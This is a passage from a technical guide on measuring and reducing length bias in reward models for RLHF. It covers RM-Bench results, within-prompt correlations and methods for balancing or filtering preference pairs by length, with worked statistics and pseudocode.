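Finer groups leave fewer pairs in each. Five length groups for each of four prompt types make 20 cells, with 250 pairs in each if the 5,000 pairs are spread evenly. At 70% accuracy, the standard error per cell is then 2.9 points, so a 95% interval extends almost 6 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 525 pairs per cell, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100. Real data are usually uneven, and pairs with a much shorter chosen response are often scarce. It helps to draw about equal numbers of test pairs for each group, then weight the groups by their original proportions when computing overall accuracy.

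Comparing two models takes fewer pairs, because both judge the same ones and only their disagreements matter. Let b be the number of pairs that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old one does:

$$\text{standard error of the difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With 500 pairs, b = 40 and c = 20, the new model is 4 points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.8 points, too large to distinguish the same improvement from noise.

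### RM-Bench: the same answers in three styles

In ordinary held-out pairs, the responses differ in content as well as length. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by rewriting the same answers at several lengths. It has 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code.

Each prompt starts with one good and one bad response, usually both from GPT-4o. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers, checked them using known solutions and unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect. For safety, the good response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, and the bad response does the opposite. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

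GPT-4o's answers are detailed and use Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o produce a version without Markdown and a short summary. Three versions of each response give nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

| Split | Comparisons (good response against bad response) | Effect of a preference for long, formatted text |
|---|---|---|
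| Easy | plain against concise; Markdown against concise; Markdown against plain | helps |
| Normal | both in the same style | little effect |
| Hard | concise against plain; concise against Markdown; plain against Markdown | hurts |

In one example, adding a single clause to a wrong sentence made a reward model score it above the correct one. The model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". When the wrong sentence also had a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

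Every response appears in all three styles, so a preference for length can't raise the average as it does on unbalanced pairs. But the average can still hide the bias. In the 2024 results, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct averaged 64.9% and 64.8%, but BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored 90.7% on Easy and 34.5% on Hard, while SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it apparently preferred the plainer versions. Normal accuracy better measures how well a model judges content, and the difference between Easy and Hard shows the direction of the bias. The model with the highest average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its successors, trained on much larger curated data, are far more robust on this benchmark.

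### Length and formatting in RM-Bench

A low Hard score doesn't show that length is the cause, because the Markdown versions are also the longest. The average token counts, for the good and the bad response, are:

| | Prompts | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 441 | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
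| Code | 228 | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

Removing the Markdown was supposed to leave the content unchanged, but it shortened responses in the safety domain by more than half, which markup alone can hardly explain. The length gap between good and bad responses also varies widely by domain. When a concise good response is compared with a detailed, plain-text bad one, the bad one is ten times as long in chat but only 24% longer in code. A reward model with the same length bias in every domain could therefore do badly in chat and look almost neutral in code.

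The most useful comparison for a length audit is concise against plain, because neither response has Markdown. Liu and colleagues used it to study length alone. It doesn't isolate length completely, since a summary leaves out information. It also uses few prompts. Chat has 129, so at 50% accuracy the standard error for this one comparison is 4.4 points. The full Hard score for chat uses three comparisons per prompt, but these share their content, so its standard error is between 2.5 and 4.4 points.

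Matching on length is another way to separate the effects of length and formatting. Wang and colleagues computed a weight for each training pair, intended to improve RM-Bench results, and the weights correlated weakly with numbered lists, bullet points and headings. These correlations nearly disappeared among the 17,029 pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, going from −0.075 to −0.006 for numbered lists. Length therefore explained most of the apparent effect of formatting in that dataset. A developer can run the same check on test data by comparing formatted and unformatted responses in length-matched pairs.

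It is less certain whether a better RM-Bench score leads to a better policy. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' RM-Bench scores and how well policies trained with those models did in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. The reward models came from only four training sets, and the p-value was 0.07.

### Holding correctness fixed

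The mathematics test of Fein and colleagues changes length while correctness stays the same. To build it, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each school problem 100 times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution, and had the same model pad the correct one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution:

| Reward model | Ordinary length | Padded | Change (points) |
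|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen AI, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it scores 83.7% when the correct ones are padded. On the padded comparison alone, it would have looked like the best of the five models. The Allen AI model falls close to chance with padding. It and the other three newer models would have passed a test that checked only for a preference for longer text.

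Padding makes text repetitive as well as long, so the newer models may be penalising repetition rather than length. Adding longer solutions that explain a step for beginners would help to separate the two effects. The test set also lacks padded wrong solutions. Comparing these with correct solutions of ordinary length would directly measure how often a model prefers length to correctness, as the Hard split does. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes, so the padded solutions are worth checking again.

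Open-ended questions have no answer key, so human judgments have to serve as the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 short questions from a chatbot comparison site, paired a concise answer to each with a more verbose version, and collected three human judgments per pair. They report the skew, which is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the verbose version, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. The skew should match the share for people, which need not be 50%. Both measures are necessary because a model could prefer the verbose version as often as people do, but in different pairs.

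When a language model rewrites an answer, it may also change the tone or correct small errors. To cancel this out, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a procedure from *RATE* (2024) that rewrites the answer twice, first to make it longer and then to make the long version short again. The test compares the two rewrites, so both have passed through the rewriting model.

Longer answers can still contain extra content. In their sample pair about the benefits of exercise, the verbose answer adds that 30 minutes a day is recommended and that exercise reduces the stress hormone cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer it for those facts. Also, with 100 pairs the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a single model's 60% preference for one length would be only two standard errors from an even split.

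### Correlation within a prompt

Computing the reward-length correlation requires several responses to each prompt, but no labels. Pooling the responses from all prompts is easier, but the result also reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts need long answers, and those answers also tend to receive high scores. This produces a correlation even if length doesn't affect the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

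Fein and colleagues show that pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ widely. They sampled 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts and tested an existing correction that estimates the length effect across prompts. Across their five reward models, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now favoured shorter responses. The pooled result would therefore have been misleading for best-of-n selection or PPO.

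A within-prompt correlation of zero doesn't prove that a reward model is neutral about length either. On school mathematics, with 64 solutions per question, the correlation was +0.03 for the Allen AI model and −0.005 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The same models lost 25 and 14 points when Fein and colleagues padded the correct solutions. This is likely because one model's solutions to one question differ in length by much less than the gap between 171 and 477 words, and a correlation can only reflect the lengths in the sample. A policy in training may well produce responses outside that range.

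A correlation can also miss a nonlinear relation between length and score. Scores of 1, 2 and 1 for answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have zero correlation with length, although length completely determines them. Zhao and colleagues found a roughly similar curve in a standard reward model. Scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases declined slightly. Averaging correlations over prompts can also hide the effect of length, since correlations of +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half average to zero.

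Finally, differences in quality may offset the length bias. In the mathematics test, wrong solutions averaged 184 words and correct ones 171. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, a model that rewards only correctness will show a slightly negative correlation between score and length, so a correlation of zero would suggest a mild preference for length. Computing the correlation among only the correct solutions removes this problem. A plot of average score against length, showing the spread across prompts, addresses the other two.

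### Tuning on the benchmark

A benchmark is no longer a fair test of a model once researchers have used it to tune that model. Wang and colleagues raised one model's Hard accuracy by 14 points, but they chose their training weights by estimating each pair's effect on the RM-Bench losses. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so they describe it as a validation set. Their result shows that reweighting can move a model towards a chosen target, but it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to a length test they hadn't used for tuning.

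*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to suppress formatting-related features inside a finished reward model without retraining. The method identifies these features from example pairs. According to the figures that Wang and colleagues quote, it raised the Hard accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B by 9.2 points when those pairs were written separately, and by 13.2 points when they came from RM-Bench. The extra 4 points may reflect a better match to RM-Bench's formatting style, which would help little elsewhere.

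The remedy is to divide the test prompts into two parts. The developer uses one to choose bin widths, weights and stopping points, and leaves the other unused until those choices are fixed. All nine comparisons from an RM-Bench prompt belong in the same part. Different benchmarks can also share prompts. RM-Bench's chat questions come from AlpacaEval, a common test of finished policies, so a developer who tunes a reward model on RM-Bench has already tuned on some of AlpacaEval's questions.

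## Balancing by discarding pairs within length bins

Once the test pairs are set aside, the simplest way to remove a length imbalance from the training pairs is to discard pairs from the larger group, usually the one where the chosen response is longer. Pairs have to be discarded separately within each bin of length difference. Otherwise the two groups can be equal in size overall while the longer response is still the chosen one in most pairs with large length differences.

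### The algorithm

The developer chooses a unit of length and a set of bins for the absolute length difference, such as 1–10 tokens, 11–20 tokens and so on. The rest takes a few lines:

```
kept = all pairs whose two responses are equally long

for each bin b:
    longer  = pairs in b whose chosen response is the longer one
    shorter = pairs in b whose chosen response is the shorter one
    n = min(size(longer), size(shorter))
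    add n pairs drawn at random from longer to kept
    add n pairs drawn at random from shorter to kept

shuffle kept
```

The bins use the absolute difference in length, so a pair whose chosen response is 15 tokens longer falls in the same bin as one whose chosen response is 15 tokens shorter, and the two offset each other. In a bin where the shorter response is chosen more often, the procedure discards shorter-chosen pairs.

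The pairs to discard have to be chosen at random. Suppose a developer tries to save the best data by keeping the pairs where annotators agreed most strongly that the longer response was better. The remaining pairs that favor the longer response then have clearer differences in quality than those that favor the shorter one. Among pairs of nearly equal quality, the shorter response is now chosen more often, and the reward model can learn a bias against length from them.

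Repeating the draw before each epoch recovers some of the discarded data and keeps each epoch balanced. In a bin with 1,700 longer-chosen and 600 shorter-chosen pairs, one draw uses 35% of the longer-chosen pairs, while two independent draws use 58% of them at least once. The gain is modest in practice because reward models rarely train for long. Singhal and colleagues usually stopped after one or two epochs.

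### Three versions of the method

Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs in WebGPT, Stack and RLCD by length difference, in bins of 10 tokens. If the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, for example, they subsampled the larger group until the two counts matched.

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe nearly the same procedure in a production pipeline. ChatGLM is a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and its reward model learned from 221,866 human comparisons of responses averaging 268 tokens. In what they call "Bucket-Based Length Balancing", Hou and colleagues sort pairs into buckets by absolute difference in tokens, then equalise the two groups in each bucket. They say finer buckets reduce the bias more, and acknowledge that some bias remained in the finished reward model. But they don't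 give the bucket width, the number of pairs left after balancing, or a comparison with an unbalanced reward model. The paper is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works, though it is good evidence that the method is practical for a deployed chatbot.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, balance more loosely. Each of their pairs has a label for a single aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train small reward models on these labels and use the scores to select pairs for DPO. To keep length bias out of the selection, they split the pairs for each aspect into just two groups: those whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and those whose chosen response is shorter. If the first group makes up a share f of the data, its share of the training sample becomes

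$$\hat f = \frac{e^{f/\tau}}{e^{f/\tau} + e^{(1-f)/\tau}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2f-1}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ controls how close the sample comes to an even split. When f is 60%, a τ of 1 lowers the share to 55% and a τ of 2 lowers it to 52.5%. Small values increase the imbalance, and a τ of 0.1 raises the share to 88%. For moderate imbalances, a τ near 0.5 leaves the share roughly unchanged, so anyone who copies the formula should check the share it produces.

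This version balances only the totals. It also barely reduced the training data for Zhang and colleagues, because they trained their reward models on 30% of the pairs. An even split then needs 15% of the data from each group, and few datasets have a group smaller than that. Developers who plan to train on a fraction of their data can balance it with little or no loss of training data, and they usually have enough pairs to do so within bins.

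The ablations in *Beyond Single* don't isolate the effect of balancing, because Zhang and colleagues combined it with a length penalty in the reward model's loss. When they removed both, the final policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by about 3 points on each of three versions of the data, and its answers became 3 to 11% longer. In another experiment, they removed only the penalty, and the unadjusted win rate of a different policy fell from 13.8% to 11.7%. The penalty evidently contributed, so the share due to balancing is unknown.

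### How many pairs survive

Let bin k hold L_k longer-chosen and S_k shorter-chosen pairs, and let E be the number of pairs with equally long responses. The number of pairs kept is

$$K = E + 2\sum_k \min(L_k, S_k)$$

The sum of the smaller counts can't exceed the smaller total. If longer-chosen pairs are in the majority overall and S is the total number of shorter-chosen ones, K is at most E + 2S. The length-heuristic accuracy h counts equally long pairs as half, so 1 − h = (S + E/2)/N, and therefore

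$$\frac{K}{N} \le 2(1-h)$$

A developer can calculate this ceiling before choosing any bins. The table applies it to the three collections of Singhal and colleagues, on the assumption that their training pairs are as unbalanced as each collection as a whole:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-heuristic accuracy | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Largest share that can survive | 89% | 81% | 74% |
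| Training pairs | 18,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs discarded, at least | 2,100 | 19,200 | 10,500 |

These imbalances are not unusual. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that the shorter response won 40.3% of the pairs in a pool called Human-155k, so balancing by discarding pairs could keep at most about 81% of them. The shorter response's share was 40.1% when length was measured in words instead of characters.

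The actual number kept is often below the ceiling. With w_k as the share of pairs in bin k and h_k as the length-heuristic accuracy there, the formula for K becomes

$$\frac{K}{N} = 1 - \sum_k w_k\,\lvert 2h_k - 1\rvert$$

Balancing a bin removes 20% of its pairs if the longer response wins 60% of the time, and half of them if it wins 75% of the time. The number removed depends on the absolute value of the imbalance, so imbalances in opposite directions add up across bins instead of cancelling. A dataset in which the longer response wins 50% of the time overall can therefore still lose many pairs.

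The argument for discarding a quarter of the labels, rather than keeping them all and giving some less weight, comes from image classification. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually agreed with the label, and discarded examples until all groups were equal in size. This left 3.4% of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A large network trained on this subset misclassified 15.1% of the group it handled worst, compared with 25.6% for a smaller network trained with weighting. As networks grew, the error rate in the worst group rose with weighting but fell with discarding.

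In a toy example, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that weighting also solved the problem, but only if training stopped at the right moment. This suggests that discarding may have less of an advantage for reward models, which train on each pair only once or twice. Discarding also does much less harm in this setting, since balancing can keep most of the preference data.

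### An example with 10,000 pairs

The following dataset has three bins and a length-heuristic accuracy of 60%, so at most 8,000 pairs can survive. Each cell gives the number of longer-chosen pairs, then the number of shorter-chosen ones:

| Length difference | Original data | Balanced in each bin | Only totals balanced | Longer-chosen share, only totals balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,900 / 2,100 | 1,900 / 1,900 | 1,267 / 2,100 | 38% |
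| Medium | 2,400 / 1,300 | 1,300 / 1,300 | 1,600 / 1,300 | 55% |
| Large | 1,700 / 600 | 600 / 600 | 1,133 / 600 | 65% |
| All | 6,000 / 4,000 | 3,800 / 3,800 | 4,000 / 4,000 | 50% |

Balancing the totals means randomly discarding a third of the pairs in which the longer response was chosen, regardless of bin. This keeps 8,000 pairs and brings the overall accuracy of the length heuristic to exactly 50%, but the longer response still wins 65% of the pairs with a large length difference. It also makes the first bin less balanced, as the longer response's win rate there falls from 47.5% to 38%.

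Discarding a third of the longer-chosen pairs in every bin reduces the odds that the longer response is chosen to two thirds of their original value. The reduction is proportionally the same in each bin, so it can't balance all the bins if their odds differ.

Balancing within each bin keeps 7,600 pairs, 400 fewer than balancing the whole dataset at once, because the imbalance in the first bin runs the other way and must be corrected separately. Discarding this additional 4% of the data makes the length heuristic useless in every bin.

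Discarding pairs this way also changes the mix of length differences in the dataset. The procedure keeps 95% of the pairs with a small length difference but only 52% of those with a large one, whose share of the dataset falls from 23% to 16%. The reward model therefore trains on fewer comparisons between very short and very long answers, where a length bias can do the most damage. Preserving the original mix would mean keeping only 52% of the pairs in every bin, which leaves about 5,200 pairs. This isn't worthwhile for a developer who wants as much data as possible, but one who needs only 3,000 pairs can have both balanced bins and the original mix.

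### Bin width and sparse tails

Hou and colleagues are right that finer bins reduce bias, but they don't mention the drawback. Equal counts in a bin don't guarantee equal length differences. In a bin from 1 to 50 tokens, the chosen response might average 35 tokens longer in the pairs where it is longer and 15 tokens shorter in the others. After balancing, it is still 10 tokens longer on average. In a balanced bin of width w, this average difference is always less than w/2, so bins of 10 tokens keep it below 5.

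Five tokens are about 11% of an average response in RLCD (45 tokens), but only 2% in Stack (236 tokens). This may be one reason why the correlation between reward and length on RLCD only fell from 0.67 to 0.62 when Singhal and colleagues balanced the data. They suspect a more general cause, which is that models rely on length when they can learn little else from the data. Balancing equalises the number of pairs that favour the longer and the shorter response, but it doesn't equalise how much the model learns from each group.

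Narrow bins waste data because small counts are uneven by chance. Take a bin of n pairs in which longer and shorter responses are equally likely to win. The expected number of discarded pairs is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{n}$$

Chance imbalance alone removes an average of 11 pairs (6%) from a bin of 200 and 3.5 pairs (18%) from a bin of 20. If 20,000 unbiased pairs were spread evenly over 100 bins, balancing would discard about 1,100 of them, and with 1,000 bins it would discard about 3,500. Discarding pairs to correct chance imbalances does little to reduce bias. In bins with a strong real imbalance, the extra loss is small because chance rarely changes which group is larger.

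The problem is worst in the tail. The bin from 401 to 410 tokens might hold three longer-chosen pairs and no shorter-chosen ones, so the algorithm would discard all three. It helps to use bins that widen as the length difference grows, such as 1–10, 11–20, 21–40, 41–80 and 81–160 tokens. A developer can also merge neighbouring bins until each holds at least 100 pairs, which keeps the loss from chance below about 8%.

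The last bin needs more care if it has no upper limit. In a bin for length differences above 320 tokens, the average difference might be 700 tokens in longer-chosen pairs and 400 in shorter-chosen ones. Equal counts would then leave the chosen response 150 tokens longer on average. Matching pairs individually is better for such a bin. For each shorter-chosen pair, the developer keeps the unused longer-chosen pair with the closest length difference, provided the two differences are within a set limit of each other.

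Sometimes the tail has almost no shorter-chosen pairs to match. The developer must then either keep a one-sided tail or drop it. Dropping it removes the imbalance but leaves the reward model with no training examples that have length differences of that size, which a policy may produce during training. I would drop a one-sided tail only after checking the reward model on test pairs with similar length differences.

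### Balancing within prompt types

Even with length bins, imbalances within different types of prompt can cancel out across the dataset and go unnoticed. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives an example from a dataset of preferences attributed to different kinds of people. The length differences centred near zero across the whole dataset, but in the pairs about AI professors the chosen responses were clearly longer, perhaps because the language model that supplied the preferences treated professors as wanting every detail.

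The remedy is to run the algorithm separately for each prompt type, but this can discard much more data. In the earlier mix, half the pairs are helpfulness pairs, where the longer response is chosen 65% of the time, and half are harmful requests, where it is chosen 40% of the time. Balancing the dataset as a whole could keep 95% of it. Balancing each half separately keeps at most 70% of the first and 80% of the second, or 75% overall.

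More prompt types also mean fewer pairs per bin. Ten types and 20 length bins make 200 cells, so a dataset of 20,000 pairs averages only 100 pairs per cell. It makes sense to use a few broad types and wide bins, and to split a type only if the audit shows that the imbalance varies within it.

Balancing each type separately still pushes every type towards 50%, even those where people have good reason to want longer answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) object to treating length the same way for every question. They contrast requests for a simple explanation, where readers tend to want detail, with narrow factual questions such as what makes garlic spicy. In Reddit data, they found that the correlation between human ratings and length differed between topics such as academia, baking and legal advice.

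Their experiment with balanced data supports the objection less well. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's error rate on "length-neutral" pairs from 64% to 37% but raised it on "length-sensitive" pairs from 19% to 44%. But Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by reading the questions. Any reward model that stops favouring longer responses will do worse on pairs where the longer response was chosen, whether or not the question needed a long answer.

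The practical answer is to give each type its own target. To reach a longer-chosen share t in a bin, the developer keeps all S shorter-chosen pairs and draws S·t/(1 − t) longer-chosen ones. If every bin has more longer-chosen pairs than its target allows, the share of data kept is

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{1-h}{1-t}$$

This leaves out equally long pairs, and with t at 50% it gives the earlier ceiling of 2(1 − h).

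### When one task loses most of the pairs

The total number of discarded pairs can hide a heavy loss in one task. Take 4,000 pairs about explanations, with the longer response winning 3,000 of them, and 6,000 pairs about code, split evenly. For simplicity, all length differences fall in one bin. Balancing without regard to task and balancing each task separately both keep 8,000 pairs, but not the same ones:

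| | Original data | Tasks balanced together | Tasks balanced separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, longer-chosen / shorter-chosen | 3,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Code, longer-chosen / shorter-chosen | 3,000 / 3,000 | 2,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |
| Explanations as a share of all pairs | 40% | 37.5% | 25% |

Balancing the tasks together leaves the longer response winning 67% of the explanation pairs and creates a new imbalance in code, where the longer response wins only 40%. Balancing each task separately removes both imbalances, but it discards half of the explanation pairs while keeping all the code pairs.

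In all 2,000 discarded pairs, the longer explanation won. Some won because the shorter explanation omitted a step or an important exception, so the remaining data have fewer examples of that failure. The reward model may become worse at judging whether an explanation is complete, and a test set made up mostly of code would barely show the change. A developer should record the number of discarded pairs by task and by bin, and read a sample of them.

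If the sample suggests that the longer explanations were often better, a higher target is reasonable. At 60%, the developer keeps 1,500 longer-chosen and 1,000 shorter-chosen explanation pairs, 500 more pairs in total than at 50%. Collecting more labels also helps, though slowly. At a 50% target, each new shorter-chosen pair lets the developer keep one more longer-chosen pair. If new explanation pairs resemble the old ones, the shorter response will be chosen in only one in four, so four new labels add just two pairs to the balanced data.

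### Combining balancing with other filters

Developers often filter preference data for other reasons, such as removing noisy labels, and these filters can introduce a length imbalance of their own. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares methods that estimate how much each training example helps a model, then keep only the top-ranked examples. The table shows how often the shorter response won among the pairs kept from Human-155k, when each method kept 10% of the pool:

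| Selection method | Shorter-chosen pairs |
|---|---|
| None (full pool) | 40.3% |
| Random selection | 39.9% |
| TRAK | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 80.6% |

Before TracIn was applied, the longer response was the chosen one in a moderate majority of pairs; afterward, the shorter response was chosen in a large majority. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues selected pairs using reward models without length correction, the chosen response was the longer one in most of the selected pairs with a large length difference. The direction of the shift evidently depends on the method and the data, so a developer has to measure it.

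Length balancing should therefore come after every other filter, because a later filter can undo it. But balancing after a strongly skewed selection discards many pairs. At most 39% of the pairs that TracIn selected could remain, or about 4% of the original pool. To keep more pairs, the selection method can be applied separately to longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs in each bin, taking the same number of top-ranked pairs from both. The two groups may still differ in how clear their labels are, so the reward model needs the same length-stratified evaluation as before.

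## Filtering out pairs that length explains

Balancing keeps a pair with a large length difference as long as another pair offsets it. A stricter approach discards every pair whose label could be due to length. One such filter keeps only length-matched pairs, whose two responses are nearly the same length. Another trains a model that relies on length and discards the pairs whose labels it predicts with confidence. Both filters are easy to run, but they can discard much more data than balancing, including some good examples.

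### Keeping only length-matched pairs

Length matching needs only a threshold, but it can discard most of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 17,029 of the 74,508 usable pairs (23%) in Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference collection, differed in length by fewer than 30 words. They analysed this subset but did not train a reward model on it. Training only on these pairs would discard the other 77% of the labels. By comparison, balancing can keep up to 80% of a dataset in which the longer response wins 60% of the time.

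A length filter removes more data from some collections than from others. Oprea and Bâra found that most length differences in HH-RLHF were close to zero, so the same threshold would probably keep more of it. Very tight thresholds leave little data in any collection. *reWordBench* (2025), a study of how reward models react to reworded inputs, compared responses obtained with two reward models and kept only cases where the lengths differed by at most 3 tokens, which left 100 to 250 comparisons per setting. Responses obtained with the newer reward model won 52% to 58% of these, with a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the smallest leads could easily be chance.

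A fixed limit also treats short and long answers differently. With a limit of 30 words, a 20-word answer can be paired with a 45-word one, but a 1,000-word answer can't be paired with one of 1,040 words. A relative limit avoids this. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, built a benchmark of 2,100 pairs of answers to questions about videos, and accepted a pair only if

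$$\frac{|\ell_1-\ell_2|}{\min(\ell_1,\ell_2)} < 0.25$$

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the word counts. Chosen answers ended up averaging 1,143 words and rejected ones 1,159. Dividing by the shorter length makes the rule the same whichever response won. Dividing by the loser's length does not: if the winner must be between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the loser, the loser can be up to 25% longer but the winner only 20%.

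Matching is easier when the developer generates the responses. For their training data, Wei and colleagues had two models write four answers each to every question, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and removed pairs with "excessive length disparity". If four of the eight answers are correct, there are 16 possible pairs, so there is a good chance that at least one is close in length. But they don't give the limit they used for the training data, and they didn't train a reward model without the filter, so the filter's effect is unknown.

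Pairs matched to within 25% in length can still be unbalanced, because the longer response may win most of them. The length-heuristic accuracy of the filtered data therefore needs checking too.

### What length-matched data leave undecided

The main weakness of length matching comes from the training objective. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out, Bradley-Terry training supervises only differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a quality term s and some function g of the length ℓ. The difference that enters the loss is then

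$$r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) = s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-) + g(\ell^+) - g(\ell^-)$$

If the two lengths are equal, the last two terms cancel, so the data don't constrain g. But the policy will produce responses of different lengths, and g will affect which of them score highest.

The same problem arises without a separate length term. For example, one reward model might score an answer by its number of correct facts, and another by its correct facts per hundred words. They rank every length-matched pair identically, so no amount of length-matched data can show which is right. But if a 100-word answer has three correct facts and a 300-word answer has six, the first model scores the long answer higher and the second scores the short one higher.

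Pairs with small length differences do provide some information. If g is a straight line, so that each extra word adds a fixed number of points, the standard error of that number is at least

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

where d_i is the length difference in pair i. If the differences in the 17,029 Skywork pairs were spread evenly between −30 and +30 words, the standard error would be about 0.0009 points per word. Over 300 words, that gives a 95% interval of about half a point either way. Half a point is enough for the longer of two equally good answers to win 62% of the time. If the other 57,479 pairs typically differed by 150 words, they would narrow the interval to about 0.03 points. The discarded pairs therefore hold nearly all the information about how length should affect the score. That information includes any bias the annotators had, which is why a developer would want to filter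 in the first place.

A length filter can work well during policy training. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to judge its own responses. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and compared them in pairs. Each response earned a reward based on its wins, but only wins over responses of similar length counted, using the 0.8 to 1.2 rule. In training on news summaries, the average length stayed near 600 tokens. Without the length controls, it passed 1,000 within a few iterations.

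Ou and colleagues also gave larger rewards to shorter winners, so this isn't a clean test of matching. Their filter also discourages unusual lengths directly, because under their formula a response much longer than the other three has no countable wins and gets a reward of zero. A reward model trained on length-matched pairs has no such safeguard, since it scores responses of any length.

*LitBench* (2025), a dataset for judging creative writing, avoids the problem by keeping stories of different lengths. It balanced the pairs within bins instead of matching them, to preserve "length diversity". Before balancing, the chosen story was longer in 65% of the pairs, so balancing can keep up to 70% of them. Length-matched pairs are more useful in a larger dataset whose other pairs, such as rewritten versions of the same answer, teach the model how to treat length.

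### Discarding pairs that a biased model predicts

The simplest biased model takes only the lengths of the two responses as input. Its confidence depends only on the length difference, so discarding every pair where it is confident amounts to length matching with a learned threshold. Discarding only the pairs it predicts correctly leaves in the pairs it gets wrong, which can reverse the length bias in the data.

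In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, the longer response wins 74% of the pairs with a large length difference. If the filter acts at 70% confidence, it affects only those pairs. Each cell gives longer-chosen pairs, then shorter-chosen ones:

| Length difference | Original data | Discard all confident predictions | Discard only correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,900 / 2,100 | 1,900 / 2,100 | 1,900 / 2,100 |
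| Medium | 2,400 / 1,300 | 2,400 / 1,300 | 2,400 / 1,300 |
| Large | 1,700 / 600 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 600 |
| Longer response wins, all pairs | 60% | 56% | 52% |

Discarding only the correctly predicted pairs makes the dataset look almost balanced, but the shorter response now wins every pair with a large length difference. A reward model could learn from those 600 pairs that a much longer answer is always worse.

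Singhal and colleagues suspected that a set of easy examples was corrupting the training data, so they tried a filter they call confidence-based truncation. It relies on an ordinary reward model, whose confidence reflects quality as well as length. They kept about half the pairs, based on the average score differences recorded during training, and trained a new reward model on them. They describe the retained pairs as low-confidence, but no pair could satisfy both of their thresholds as printed, so the exact selection is unclear.

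The table shows their results for the standard reward model and the one trained on the filtered data, and for the PPO policies trained against each:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 58.8% | 70% → 59.5% | 80% → 77.2% |
| Reward-length correlation | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.31 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Mean response length of the policy (tokens) | 230 → 141 | 257 → 244 | 94 → 97 |
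| Win rate of the new policy over the standard one | 44% | 44% | 50% |

The filter lowered accuracy on all three collections and left a clear correlation with length. Stack had the largest drop in correlation, but the new reward model's 59.5% accuracy there is no better than always picking the longer answer, which gets 59.6%.

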